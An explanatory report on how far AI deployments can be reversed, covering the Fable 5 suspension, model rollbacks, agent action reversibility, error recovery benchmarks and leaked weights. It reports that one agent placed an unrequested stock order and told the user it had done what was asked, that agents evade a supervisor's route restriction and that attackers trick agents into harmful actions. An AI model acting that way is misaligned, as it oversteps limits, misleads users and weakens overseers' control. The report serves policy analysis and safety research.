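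In the 2023 framework's terms, the government had asked for a restriction on some users, but the result was a shutdown. Anthropic could have applied the order more narrowly if it had already known its customers' nationalities, though collecting that information would have reduced their privacy.

### Why the government and Anthropic disagreed

Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a copy of his letter that Reuters saw, reported in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the government acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get round its safeguards). The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened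 its own defences.

Anthropic later explained that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had argued from the start that withdrawing models over such narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases across the industry.

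Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it had a great deal of money at stake. If the results are right, though, the suspension took little away from attackers, who could have used another model for the same job. The government had a more general reason to worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Fable's safeguards are what prevent the public from using Mythos's abilities, and Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find a jailbreak that opens up a wide range of them. It is debatable whether one minor bypass makes such a jailbreak much more likely.

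The two sides also disagreed about what had happened before the release. The official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause, while a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

The legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department previously advised companies that using software remotely is not an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government had not published the order, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) criticises the secrecy for leaving industry and the public unsure what threat the order addressed.

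### What the suspension cost

The loss was small for some customers. Willison, for example, spent part of the next day working on a database problem with Opus 4.8, which found several promising solutions.

Security teams had more to lose, because they had been using the Mythos models to find weaknesses before attackers did. Mozilla, for example, used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, which it later fixed, according to Scientific American. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that defenders had limited time to prepare before attackers made full use of advanced AI, and that the order shortened that time. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Axios'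 *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

Nobody seems to have measured how many vulnerabilities stayed open because of the suspension. The harm would depend on how much worse the replacement model was at finding them, and on whether attackers had something better.

Restoring access took far longer than removing it. On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this first group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1, almost 19 days after the cut-off. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

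They got a slightly different product. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 passes the request to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user.

Anthropic also proposed scoring future jailbreaks by how much capability each one unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. It promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and to have a team watching for reports around the clock. An agreed scale might have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic drew opposite conclusions from much the same evidence about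 how serious the problem was.

### What remains after the model has gone

Rolling back a model changes its future answers but cannot undo what people have already done on its advice. Suppose that on the Saturday after the GPT-4o update, a man asked ChatGPT in earnest about his idea for a cereal cafe, was encouraged, and signed a lease on Monday morning. By Tuesday, the next person with such an idea might have got a more sceptical answer, but the man would still owe the rent.

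Rolling back or withdrawing a model doesn't remove copies of its output either. People paste the output into emails, reports and software, and publish it on websites, and the developer usually has no way to find these copies. If an attacker used Fable 5 to find a vulnerability between June 9 and June 12, the attacker still knew about it on June 13, and only the owner of the vulnerable software could fix it. An AI agent's actions in other systems are even harder to reverse.

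The developer can at least try to find out who received bad answers. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. With records like these, a developer could search for other uses of the same jailbreak, block the accounts involved and warn likely victims. It could also contact people who had received dangerous medical advice. Under zero data retention, it might have no records to search.

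Some of the fault can persist in conversations that began before the rollback. When a user continues one, the restored model normally reads the earlier messages before it answers. Those messages may include several pages of flattery written by the withdrawn version, and some of that may influence what the restored model writes next.

The most serious harms are to people's health. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update can't be blamed for all of these cases, because it was fully live for only a few days and some of the conversations began before it. But the cases do show how little a rollback can repair when a fault has affected someone's mind, particularly if the replacement has a milder form of the same fault.

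Withdrawing a model can also distress people who have come to depend on it. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default, some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality. As GPT-4o's final withdrawal approached in February 2026, some users tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*), which OpenAI would have no way to roll back.

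## Which actions of AI agents can be reversed?

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by editing files, moving money or sending messages. Rolling back the model doesn't undo those actions, so someone has to reverse each one separately, and some actions in a single task may be much harder to reverse than others. Suppose a company asks an agent to settle a supplier's invoice. The agent picks the wrong supplier, renames the invoice file, pays that supplier $500 and emails it a statement of the account. The company can change the file name back in seconds. It can ask for the money back and will probably get it. But it can't undo the disclosure, because the wrong supplier now knows what the company buys and at what price.

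A company that lets an agent work alone therefore has to plan recovery action by action, preferably before the agent starts.

### Five classes of action

*POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky agent actions, explains that research on automated planning traditionally calls an action reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. This definition doesn't specify who can take those further actions or what resources they would require. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) considers both and sorts actions into five classes.

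| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can bring back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then report it |
| R2, compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Creating a database table that the agent can delete later | Ask first, or stay within an agreed budget |
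| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing who has access to an account | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or compensate for it | Sending confidential data to an outsider | Never act alone |

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect. The class also depends on the details of the request, because the same database tool may read a record or delete it. If the software does not recognise an action, it classifies the action as R4.

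The classes do not measure how much harm an action does. Emailing a customer a birthday greeting is irreversible but trivial, while a compensable mistake can do serious harm before the compensation arrives.

Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three conditions:

- somebody saved the complete earlier state, or the system keeps a history of it;
- whoever is acting already has the authority to write that state back, without another person's help;
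- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The company cannot fully reverse the agent's email that sent prices to the wrong supplier. It needs the supplier to delete its copy, and the supplier has already seen the prices.

Because of the third condition, Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete the message. Deleting the message removes a stored copy but not what its readers have learned. R4 also applies to a message that the agent deletes unread after ten seconds, because the agent needs to know the class before it sends the message, when nobody can know whether the deletion will come in time.

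An action is harder to classify when it discloses information as a side effect. If an agent edits a shared page and the website automatically notifies the page's followers, Waghmare and Sufi classify the action by whether the agent can reverse the edit. Someone concerned about what the followers saw would put it in a higher class.

### How common are irreversible actions?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. They put 333 tools in R0 (changes nothing), 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4 (irreversible). The irreversible tools make up 21% of the total, but 57% of the tools that change anything.

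These labels are drafts that the researchers wrote with AI assistance, and the only check on them was weak. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, finding too little evidence to rate the other two. For most of the sample, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. His ratings matched 75 of the 148 labels. Of the other 73 tools, he put 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one.

The disagreement was greatest over tools labeled "restorable", which matter most to anyone hoping to rely on recovery. Sufi reviewed all 31 of them and agreed with the label for one. He agreed about 30 of the 34 irreversible tools in his sample. One coauthor with an AI assistant can't establish which ratings are correct, but the pattern suggests that claims that an agent can undo an action need closer checking than claims that it can't.

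Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls, which are individual requests from an agent to a tool, and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents spend much of their time reading and editing files. Claude classified each call without seeing the rest of the session, and the sample covers only Anthropic's customers.

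Even 0.8% is about 8,000 calls in that sample. An agent that makes 100 calls during a long task will take about one irreversible action on average, although some agents will take many and others none.

An agent can disclose private data even by reading a web page, because its request can carry the data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi applied different approval rules to recordings of earlier agent runs, including 29 in which they could identify the harmful action that an attacker had tricked the agent into taking. Requiring approval for every change would have stopped the agent before 18 of these actions. A rule that also covered web visits after the agent had read data would have stopped it before all 29, with only nine more approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs (1,904 instead of 1,895). Nobody answered these requests, so the figures don't show whether a busy person would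 have refused the harmful ones.

### Undoing an edit without losing a colleague's work

Restoring a saved copy can erase correct changes made after the copy was saved. Suppose an agent wrongly changes a sales figure in the first paragraph of a report at nine o'clock, and the system has saved the original. At ten, a colleague corrects a name in the third paragraph. At eleven, somebody notices the wrong figure. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to undo the agent's edit in this situation.

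1. **Restore the whole file.** The system replaces the current report with the saved original. The sales figure is right again, but the colleague's correction has gone.
2. **Restore only if nothing else has changed.** The system compares the current report with the version that the agent left. They differ, so it leaves the report alone for a person to sort out. The colleague's correction survives, and for now so does the wrong figure.
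3. **Merge.** The system compares the original with the agent's version to find what the agent changed, then compares the agent's version with the current report to find what the colleague changed. The edits are in different paragraphs, so it can reverse the first and keep the second.

If the colleague had rewritten the line the agent changed, the merge could not have separated the two edits. When this happened in the tests, the merge left the file for a person to resolve.

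| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else edits the file | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 | Restored, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's edit lost, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | Only the agent's edit removed, 4 of 4 |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's edit lost, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 | File left alone, 4 of 4 |

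The four test files differed only in their characters and line endings, and nobody edited a file while the system was restoring it. So the experiment can't show how often merging would work in a real office. But the losses in the first column don't depend on the sample, because replacing a whole file always removes whatever people have added since.

In a similar case, an agent created a database table, someone else added a row to it, and deleting the table to undo the agent's action also erased the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that only compared the two states would have reported a perfect recovery.

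Waghmare and Sufi found another problem in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. They tested a standard command that undoes the latest saved change. If another contributor had saved a change after the agent, the command removed that change from the current history and left the agent's mistake in place.

Recovery can also depend on details that the agent is unlikely to check. In tests that closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain box, but Safari did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. The test setups differed, so the browsers may not explain the whole difference. Even so, labeling "close a tab" as either reversible or irreversible will be wrong for some users.

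### Why restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo a payment

Many agent programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's state that let it return to an earlier point and try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both the agent's context and the environment it works in, while keeping information from the failed attempt. *ChronoMem* (2026) describes one that returns an agent's whole long-term memory to an earlier version when a user asks in ordinary language. This second system is not designed to undo what the agent has done to other companies' services.

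A checkpoint can restore only what the agent's own program controls, and using one can make an outside mistake worse. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The bank makes the payment, but then the agent crashes, and its program restores a checkpoint from just before the payment. The restored agent has no record of having paid, so it sends Bob another $500.

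To avoid paying twice, banks treat a second payment request with the same reference number as a repeat. This works for ordinary software, which sends an identical request when it retries. But a language model rewrites the request and may give it a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment.

Zheng and colleagues tested an AI agent with a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate payment in all ten runs that restored a checkpoint and in none of the ten that did not. The researchers used only one model, but they also found reports of related problems in 12 agent frameworks, including duplicate emails and repeated charges to customers.

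Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not tested, keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. If a restored agent requested a payment it had already made, the system would return the earlier result without contacting the bank. This would prevent a second payment but wouldn't recover the first if it went to the wrong person.

Another approach is to prepare a compensating action for each step. *POLAR* describes a system, SagaLLM, that plans these actions in advance and carries them out in reverse order if the task fails. For example, an agent that booked a flight and then a hotel would cancel the hotel first and then the flight. This depends on the airline and the hotel cooperating, and the traveller might still owe a cancellation fee, though the amount would be known beforehand.

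### What people want from an agent that has caused harm

An agent may have to choose between several responses to a mistake. After installing a malicious update, for example, it could disconnect the computer, remove the update or wipe the whole disk. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied which responses people prefer.

Researchers asked 20 people with programming skills to compare recovery plans and explain their choices. They drew eight qualities from the answers, including speed, focus, likelihood of success and respect for the user's choices. Another 230 people then used these qualities to judge 1,130 pairs of plans. This second group tended to prefer fast, narrowly focused plans, and the more comprehensive they thought a plan was, the less likely they were to choose it.

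The researchers used these judgments to help an agent choose a recovery plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since overtaken, wrote ten plans for each problem. In one version of the system, a second model compared the plans using the eight qualities, and in the other, a small model trained on the 1,130 human judgments scored them. The agent then tried to carry out the chosen plan.

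Li and colleagues tested the results on BackBench, a set of 50 scenarios they built on a simulated desktop computer. The scenarios cover lost access to systems, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security problems. The agent can take at most 15 or 50 steps in each one, such as clicks or typed commands. People watched videos of two attempts at the same problem and chose the better one.

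The researchers converted these choices into ratings like those in chess, where a lead of *d* points means that people should prefer an agent's work with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

The version trained on human judgments scored 120 points above Claude without either system, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. The version that used the list of qualities scored 75 points above Claude alone, which corresponds to winning 61%. An AI judge also preferred both versions to Claude alone but ranked the one that used the list higher, so there is little reason to think one is better than the other.

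These percentages measure preference, and people may prefer one recovery to another even when both fail. In one scenario, the agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee information in a company-wide chat channel. In the paper's example recovery, the agent deletes the message, checks that only the accounting team still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake. These steps contain the leak well, but colleagues may have already opened the spreadsheet.

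People also disagreed about what counts as a good recovery. When two people judged the same pair of plans, their agreement was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to real differences in values, but some of it could equally arise because it is hard to judge a long technical plan for a computer one has never used. Either way, an agent that follows the average preference will often choose a recovery that its own user would not have wanted.

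### Can agents repair their own mistakes?

BackBench starts by telling the agent that it has caused harm, but outside a test, the agent may not notice the harm. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 errors that agents had made in simulated tasks, such as changing the wrong customer's phone line. They recreated the situation just after each error and had other models continue from there, with varying amounts of help.

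A recovery counted as complete only if the model corrected the error, damaged nothing else and finished the original task. In tasks with a simulated customer, the model also had to tell the customer about the error. The table gives the share of complete recoveries for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the 12 models, and for all the models together.

| Help the model received | GPT-6.1-sol | All models |
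|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 2% |
| A notice that an earlier action was wrong | 15% | 2% |
| The location of the wrong action | 16% | 2% |
| A repair plan | 27% | 5% |

Most models did no better after being told which action was wrong, so they had trouble both noticing the error and working out what to do about it.

Before the test, the researchers found a working correction for 57 of the errors and proved that 15 were impossible to correct. They could not determine whether the other 57 could be corrected. On the correctable errors that it attempted, GPT-6.1-sol completed 54% of recoveries with a plan.

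One of the impossible cases shows how strict the definition is. A user asked an agent to add a company to a list of stocks to watch. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy a share and told the user it had done what they asked. The trading software could cancel the order but not erase it from the records, so Dokme and colleagues counted the error as impossible to correct. If the order was still open, most users would probably accept a cancellation, which makes the mistake compensable in Waghmare and Sufi's terms.

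Dokme and colleagues also traced 30 errors through the rest of the original tasks to find out when correction became impossible. Nine could not be corrected once the mistaken action was taken, so even instant detection would have been too late. Another 14 were still correctable when the task ended, and the researchers could not determine the exact point for the remaining seven.

An agent can finish its task and still leave an error uncorrected. In one group of tests, which simulated everyday apps, models passed the original task's checks in 84 runs but left the error in place in 40 of them, including some with a duplicate payment. A company that monitors only whether its agents finish their work would count all 84 runs as successes.

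Models are quickly getting better at recovering from errors. Dokme and colleagues repeated 18 of the correctable customer-service errors three times with each of several models. Without help, the older GPT-5.5 failed all 54 recovery attempts, while GPT-6.1-sol succeeded in 20. The study tested no commercial models from other companies, so it may understate what the best agents can do.

### Can a supervisor still stop a group of agents?

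When many agents work together, the ability to stop a particular kind of action may matter more than the ability to reverse individual actions. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, propose a way to measure the ability to stop a kind of action. They imagine a delivery company whose planning agents send routes to dispatching agents. A supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes. Other agents learn to save old routes and repair broken communication links, which makes deliveries faster. The next time the supervisor withholds the routes, vehicles enter the closed region anyway, although no agent has broken a rule.

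The supervisor needs at least one intervention that satisfies two conditions:

*risk ≤ ε and service ≥ u*

Risk is the worst-case probability that a vehicle still enters the closed region, even after the agents adapt. It must not exceed ε, the highest probability the supervisor will accept. Service is the amount of useful delivery work that continues elsewhere, and it must be at least u, the minimum the company needs. Shutting everything down meets the first condition but not the second. Anthropic had to accept that kind of result with Fable 5, when it could not exclude foreign users without cutting off everyone.

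Han and Boyle suggest testing for such an intervention each time the agents gain a new ability, and adding a replacement before the old intervention stops working. The delivery company could require current permission for every trip into a region, which would make saved routes harmless. Han and Boyle plot the lowest achievable risk at each level of service and call the curve the revocability frontier.

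This is a research proposal without experiments, and its hardest part is estimating the worst case for agents that keep learning. A supervisor may also not know every way around a restriction, particularly if the agents' records are incomplete. Even a perfect restriction applies only to future trips, so the company would still have to deal with any vehicle already in the region.

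## Can leaked model weights be contained?

The supervisor in the delivery example could close a region because the dispatching agents still needed routes, but people who copy a model's weights need nothing more from its developer. They can run the model on computers they own or rent, retrain it for other purposes, remove its safeguards and pass it on.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use, improve its safeguards, ban users or withdraw it, as the UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o when it became too flattering, but it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading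 from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could have published a better version, but nobody would have had to install it.

### Stolen access and stolen weights

A provider can cancel a stolen access key but cannot revoke stolen weights, so a developer needs to notice a theft of weights while it is happening. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Copying a file of that size over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about three and a half hours. If the developer cut the connection after an hour, the thief would have less than a third of the model, which would be far less useful than the whole. (The intruder in the Fireworks breach got only incomplete weights.) If the developer noticed only after four hours, it could still look for the thief, but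 the thief would already have a working model.

### How LLaMA leaked

The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a set of four language models that Meta announced on February 24, 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. CyberScoop reported that Meta planned to decide on applications case by case.

A week later, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people downloading a file also send pieces of it to each other, so there is no central copy to delete. One person filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link.

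*Runaway LLaMA* reports that users soon put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that Meta asked for their removal. On March 20, 17 days after the leak, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one project. Meta alleged that most of the project's many copies infringed its rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the original and all its copies, 403 repositories in total.

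One letter led a major website to remove 403 copies, but it didn't affect the torrents or the files already on people's computers. The takedowns probably made LLaMA harder to find for people who looked only on well-known sites, but nobody seems to have measured how many gave up. In July 2023 Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, so the leaked version soon gave people little advantage.

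### Which measures can reach whom?

A developer can slow the spread or use of its leaked weights in several ways, but each affects only some of the people who might have a copy.

| Measure | Who it can reach | Who it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Takedown notice | Websites that comply with copyright law | Torrent users, people with private copies, and hosts that ignore the notice |
| Trade-secret injunction | A known employee, business partner or competitor within the court's power | Anonymous thieves and most foreign governments |
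| Tracing the leaker | An insider or approved recipient | Everyone who got a copy from that person |
| Limits on computing hardware | People who need to rent or import many advanced chips | Governments and companies that already own enough chips, and anyone running a small model |
| Cooperation from hosting platforms | People who look for models on popular sites | People who send each other files directly |

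Takedown notices have a legal weakness as well as a practical one. It is unclear whether copyright protects weights, because software, not a person, sets the numbers during training.

Trade-secret law may suit weights better. It protects valuable information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, and a court can order a former employee or a competitor to stop using it. Such an order works best before the secret spreads. In *FMC v. Taiwan Tainan Giant* (1984), a US federal appeals court wrote that a trade secret, once lost, is "lost forever".

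An owner who acts too late may be unable to get a court to stop others from sharing a leaked secret. The film industry's licensing body sued people who had posted a program that defeated the copy protection on DVDs. In 2004 a California appeals court threw out an injunction against one of them, Andrew Bunner, because the information had already spread so widely that it was probably no longer secret. A developer whose weights had been on BitTorrent for a month could face the same objection. It could still sue the original thief for damages, but it would have to find the thief, who might not have enough money to pay.

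Licence terms are no easier to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese researchers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

A developer could identify who leaked a model by giving each approved recipient a copy with slightly different weights, which would work as a hidden serial number. UK AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares such marks to fingerprints in a criminal investigation, and warns that people can get round them with some effort. The developer also needs a leaked copy to examine, and may never get one if a thief runs the model privately.

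Hardware is a more serious obstacle for some thieves. A file the size of Kimi K3 fits on a portable drive, but running the model at a useful speed requires holding it in the memory of specialised chips. Nvidia's H200, a common data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 12 H200s. Few individuals own that many, so most would have to rent them from a cloud company, which could close the account if it learned what the customer was running. Hardware also limits how many copies a thief can run at once, which matters if they plan to attack thousands of targets.

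Governments can restrict chip exports too, although buyers find ways around the rules. ComplexDiscovery reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips through a site in Thailand. Hardware limits also weaken with time. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the best models from a year earlier or less.

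Platforms such as Hugging Face can refuse to host a leaked model, and UK AISI expects that stopping downloads can still slow its spread. But Hugging Face had more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, so it would have to rely on software to find leaked ones. Software that only checks for identical files would miss a copy that someone had compressed or retrained.

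All these measures work better against the public than against a determined thief. They could keep a leaked model away from most casual users, but a foreign intelligence service that stole it would have its own chips and wouldn't need Hugging Face.

### How much danger does a leak add?

People can keep a leaked model forever, but it won't necessarily do lasting harm. They have little use for it if they can legally download a model that is at least as good. Researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford therefore proposed assessing *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models and older technology such as web search.

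The most useful comparison for stolen weights is usually the best open-weight model. A criminal can already use a stronger hosted model, but its developer can monitor requests and close the account. The stolen copy provides the same abilities without those controls.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated how long ago a public closed model first matched the best open-weight one. On December 3, 2026, this lag was 93 days. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November, but the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Epoch AI used a different measure of general ability and found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

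The lag is longer for cyberattacks. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's security team used to study the July break-in at the company. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. UK AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3.

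These figures allow a rough estimate of what a theft adds. Suppose a company releases the world's best model on September 1 and a thief copies the weights on December 1. If open-weight models are four months behind, an equally good one should appear around January 1, so the thief gets an uncontrolled model of that quality about a month early. In general,

*months gained = lag − age of the model when stolen*

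or zero if the model is older than the lag. The table uses four months for general ability and six and a half for cyberattacks.

| When the thief copies the weights | Months gained, general ability | Months gained, cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Two months before release | 6 | 8.5 |
| On the day of release | 4 | 6.5 |
| Three months after release | 1 | 3.5 |
| Seven months after release | 0 | 0 |

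The most damaging theft is of a model that its developer has not released yet. A company that can heavily guard only some of its weights should probably start with the newest.

The estimate assumes that open-weight developers keep catching up at the same speed. UK AISI warns that its results do not predict whether these developers will match the large jumps in cyber ability seen in two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026. If the stolen model is a similar jump, the thief could stay ahead of open-weight models for much longer than the average lag.

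Benchmarks may also make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that they lagged by about three months on average. But a contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *How far behind are open models* points out that METR's November 2025 evaluation put Moonshot's Kimi K2 level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released almost nine months earlier.

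### Why a few months may be enough

A short lead could still allow serious harm, especially in computer security. The code that fixes a weakness in the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update. An attacker can work out the weakness from the fix and attack people who still have the old version. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done this for six Firefox releases, producing attacks that needed only one click from the victim and cost about $1,000 each. Attackers could use such methods within days of getting a model, long before open-weight models caught up.

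UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. If someone steals a model on the day of its release, defenders get no head start on the thief. If the thief then uses it to steal a hospital's records in the first month, the release of an equally good open-weight model in the fourth month doesn't undo that theft.

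A thief may also build on the weights. If a company seven months behind its rivals stole the best model, it could catch up immediately, then continue training the model or use it to help develop the next one. Whether it stayed level would depend on its chips and researchers. The formula above doesn't account for this further development because it assumes that the thief only runs the stolen model.

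There is little direct evidence on how often any of this happens. Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not take this as proof of safety. Models have improved a great deal since the LLaMA leak, so its aftermath is weak evidence of what would happen if someone leaked one of today's best models.

### Copying a model through its answers

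Someone can copy many of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer sends one model many prompts, collects the answers and trains another model to answer the same way. Developers often do this with their own models, for example to make a cheaper version. Most companies' terms of use forbid customers from doing it to build a competitor.

Someone with stolen or unauthorised access to a model can use its answers to train a new model, a process called distillation. The provider can close the account, but it cannot take back the answers or remove their influence from the new model. Distillation usually copies a model less completely than stealing its weights does, because the new model learns only from the answers its developer collects.

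In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused mostly China-based groups of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he said the groups hid behind proxy accounts and jailbroke models.

In a September 2026 advisory on distillation, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers. They also sent requests through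 resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide customers' locations. If a provider blocked one route, their software automatically switched to another.

The agencies recommend three responses:

- look for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use as much as they can;
- subtly change the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less;
- share information with other AI companies, cloud providers and resellers, since each may see only part of a campaign.

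Changing the answers could hurt innocent customers. A company that tests models in bulk might be mistaken for a distiller and get worse answers without knowing why. Anthropic had already dropped one secret limit on Fable 5 after researchers complained.

The accusations are also hard to assess from outside. The advisory says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. A Moonshot executive denied distillation in July, and ComplexDiscovery notes that several researchers doubted there had been enough time for it. Fable 5 was publicly available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. That might be long enough for a final round of training, but probably not for much more.

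At least one detail in the advisory looks wrong. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither came out until later in 2025. This suggests reading the lists of models with some caution, though it doesn't clear DeepSeek, since the mistake may be only in the dates.

### Should developers publish weights on purpose?

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, responded on July 24 by publishing a letter from 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. By the following Tuesday it had 77 signatories, including Google and OpenAI. Anthropic was the only frontier AI company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

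*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter from Nvidia, concedes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability, and that more people can find and fix a model's faults when its weights are public. They also consider it dangerous to depend on a few closed models, which can fail or be breached without outsiders noticing. They cite economic benefits too, such as lower prices and less dependence on one supplier.

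Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a July 27 company post that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

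Amodei and the signatories disagreed mainly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more. His main example was biology, where he feared an attacker could use a model to make a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

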